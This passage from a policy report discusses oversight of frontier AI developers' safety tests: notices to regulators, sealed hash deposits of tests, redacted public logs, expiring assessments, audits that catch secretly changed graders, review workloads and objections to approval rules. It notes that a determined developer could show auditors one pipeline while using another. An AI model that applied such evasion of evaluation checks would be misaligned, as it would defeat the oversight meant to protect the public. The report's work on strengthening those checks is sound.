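| UK AISI | About $80 million a year; over three times CAISSI's staff | Voluntary | None |
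| California | Still building its capacity | Published frameworks and risk summaries | None, but it can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework |
| Licensed US verifiers | None yet | Unredacted records, if the FRONTIER Act passes | None in the July text |
| The public | Varies | Published documents | None |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. New York's oversight office won't have powers until the state's law takes effect in January.

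A developer should probably send each notice to one body with legal power over the developer, and that body would pass the relevant parts on to others. In the EU that would be the AI Office. The US has no equivalent, but a developer could create a similar check by promising in its safety framework not to base a release decision on a new grader until a named outside evaluator agrees. California's law would make the promise binding, although the developer could remove it by publishing and justifying the change.

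### How to check a notice without leaking the test

Different readers need different versions of a notice. A full notice about M2's stricter grader would contain the grader's instructions, the 200 tasks and examples of accepted answers. If the tasks leaked, later models might train on them, and answers to a biology test could be dangerous in themselves. Scale AI withheld the data from a chemistry test it built with CAISSI because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But if the developer wrote only that it had "improved its grading", nobody could check the claim.

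The developer could make a **sealed deposit** of the complete test by running the files through a program that produces a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and sending the code to the outside body. Changing even one character in the files changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the files from it. An inspector could later run the same program on the developer's files to confirm that they hadn't changed. The developer should add some random text to the files first, because otherwise an outsider could test guesses about a short file, such as whether it contains a threshold of 50% or 60%.

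A hash doesn't show whether the test is good. It also doesn't show whether the developer used the test, so the software should record the hash with every test run. The developer should also number its deposits, so that it can't secretly deposit five versions and later reveal only the most convenient one. For the most important tests, the outside body should hold an encrypted copy in case the developer loses or deletes its own.

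A **redacted public log** would show everyone else what changed without revealing the tasks. The entry for the stricter grader could give the date, the reason, the scores of M1 and M2 under both graders, the new threshold of 43% and the reviewer's name. Uuk similarly recommends that the European Commission publish redacted summaries of its own evaluations, a step the March draft didn't require.

Reviewers who need the tasks themselves could get them through a secure channel. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest encrypted transfers, temporary accounts, records of who opened each file, and on-site reading rooms. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an evaluator can work without exposing sensitive information. Enclaves aren't yet practical at scale, partly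 because everyone involved has to be online at the same time. All of these arrangements take up the developer's staff time, and an evaluator that works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another.

### How long an outside assessment stays valid

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion if an assumption stops being true. They would examine slow-changing matters such as company governance at regular intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for smaller changes.

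An outside reviewer might accept M2's score of 48% and the threshold of 43% only for the deposited grader, a budget of at least 50 million tokens per task and the tools M2 had during the test. Like a predetermined change plan, the acceptance would then lapse if M2 got a new kind of tool, even if the test stayed the same. An expiry date would also help, since the reviewer may not think of every relevant condition.

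Outside evaluators often have too little time to set such conditions carefully. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a new model. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If evaluators used the time between releases to review changes to the test, they could spend more of those days on the model.

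Auditors also need ways to find changes that nobody reported. They can compare the hashes recorded during test runs with the deposited ones, check computing bills for signs of a sudden fall in the token budget, and regrade saved answers. If the developer secretly switched to a grader that changes 3.5% of verdicts, equivalent to 7 of the 200 tasks, an auditor who regraded 100 randomly chosen answers would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one changed verdict. An AI judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answer, so the auditor would first have to measure how often the approved judge does this.

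These checks work best against carelessness. A developer determined to cheat could show auditors one pipeline and use another for its decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. According to the paper, the top two are not yet feasible.

### How much work would it be?

AI models and their tests change faster than many regulators decide applications. In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. METR replaced part of its task set in January and corrected its statistical model in March. The FDA aims to decide within four months on 90% of the drug manufacturing changes that need prior approval, and some European banks waited several years for decisions on their models. A four-month review that began when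 Anthropic released Fable 5 would have ended after Fable 5.1 came out.

No regulator has run such a system for AI tests, so its workload is uncertain. For a rough estimate, suppose five developers each make 200 changes a year, and each seeks approval for 10, gives notice of 30 and only records the other 160. An outside body would then receive 50 applications and 150 notices a year. It might also audit 8 randomly chosen changes at each developer.

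| Task | Assumed work per case | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 applications | Two specialists for two weeks | 200 person-weeks |
| 150 notices | Half a day | 15 person-weeks |
| 40 audited changes | Two days | 16 person-weeks |

The total is 231 person-weeks, or about five full-time specialists if each works 44 weeks a year. If each application instead took four specialists four weeks, the body would need about 19 specialists, nearly half the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Assuming each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the system would cost between $1.6 million and $5.7 million a year. A government could afford that, but the higher figure would take more than half of CAISI's present budget. A House bill would raise that budget to $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI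 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Applications would also arrive unevenly, because developers often revise tests shortly before a release. If three developers each submitted four applications in the same month, the body would need about 11 specialists that month, even on the lower estimate of the work. Hiring them would be hard, since they could earn more at the companies whose tests they review.

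Developers would have to pay for bridging studies too. Running 200 tasks five times each on three models with two harnesses takes 6,000 attempts. AISI reported a cost of $10 per attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens, so this study would cost about $60,000. Regrading saved answers would usually be much cheaper. For a company that spends billions on AI, a delayed release would almost certainly cost far more than the tests.

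### The case against approval

The most important objection to an approval rule is that it would **keep weak tests in use**. King opposes writing today's technical standards into law because they may not suit future models. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay leaves society exposed to serious risks. The NRC makes a similar argument about reactor methods in its 2026 proposal. The rule could partly avoid this problem by letting stricter tests take effect immediately, with later notice, as the FDA does when a drug maker adds a test. That wouldn't help when a better test makes a model look less dangerous, and developers will sometimes be right that the old result was a false alarm.

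For those changes, the main worry is delay. One remedy is deemed consent, where the developer may go ahead if the reviewer hasn't objected by a deadline. The FDA's 30-day notices already work much like this. But an overworked reviewer might let important changes through unread. A safer version would let the developer rely on the new test after 30 days, but not remove a safeguard until someone outside the company had checked the bridging study. If the reviewer missed the deadline, a licensed verifier could do the check instead.

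Under this version, the developer could usually release M2 on time with the extra safeguards. The delay would be a much greater burden if the old test suggested that M2 was too dangerous to release at all. ARI would accept such a delay in a similar situation. Its blueprint says that if officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until they resolve the dispute.

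Requiring approval could also favour large firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often benefit from regulation because it keeps competitors out. A $60,000 study would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a small company. ARI and King both support limiting the strictest duties to the largest developers. ARI's blueprint covers only companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. However, King notes that the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier would not cover a company that spends more than $10 billion but has little revenue.

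Another risk is **false assurance**, where customers and officials assume that an approved test is a good one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Its assurance levels are meant to show how much an auditor checked. ARI would deny developers any legal immunity for passing an examination, so they would still have a reason to look for faults themselves. Later audits of a random sample of approved changes could show how often the reviewers were wrong.

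Finally, officials could **use the power for other purposes**. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. Transformer attributes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable to a struggle among the president's advisers, in which CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence. A government that could refuse a new grader might do so to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's draft bill would make officials go to court before blocking a model, but critics say this would make a dangerous model much harder to stop. ARI instead proposes emergency orders that take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. For a disputed test, written reasons and a quick appeal would probably be enough, as long as the developer kept the existing safeguards in the meantime.
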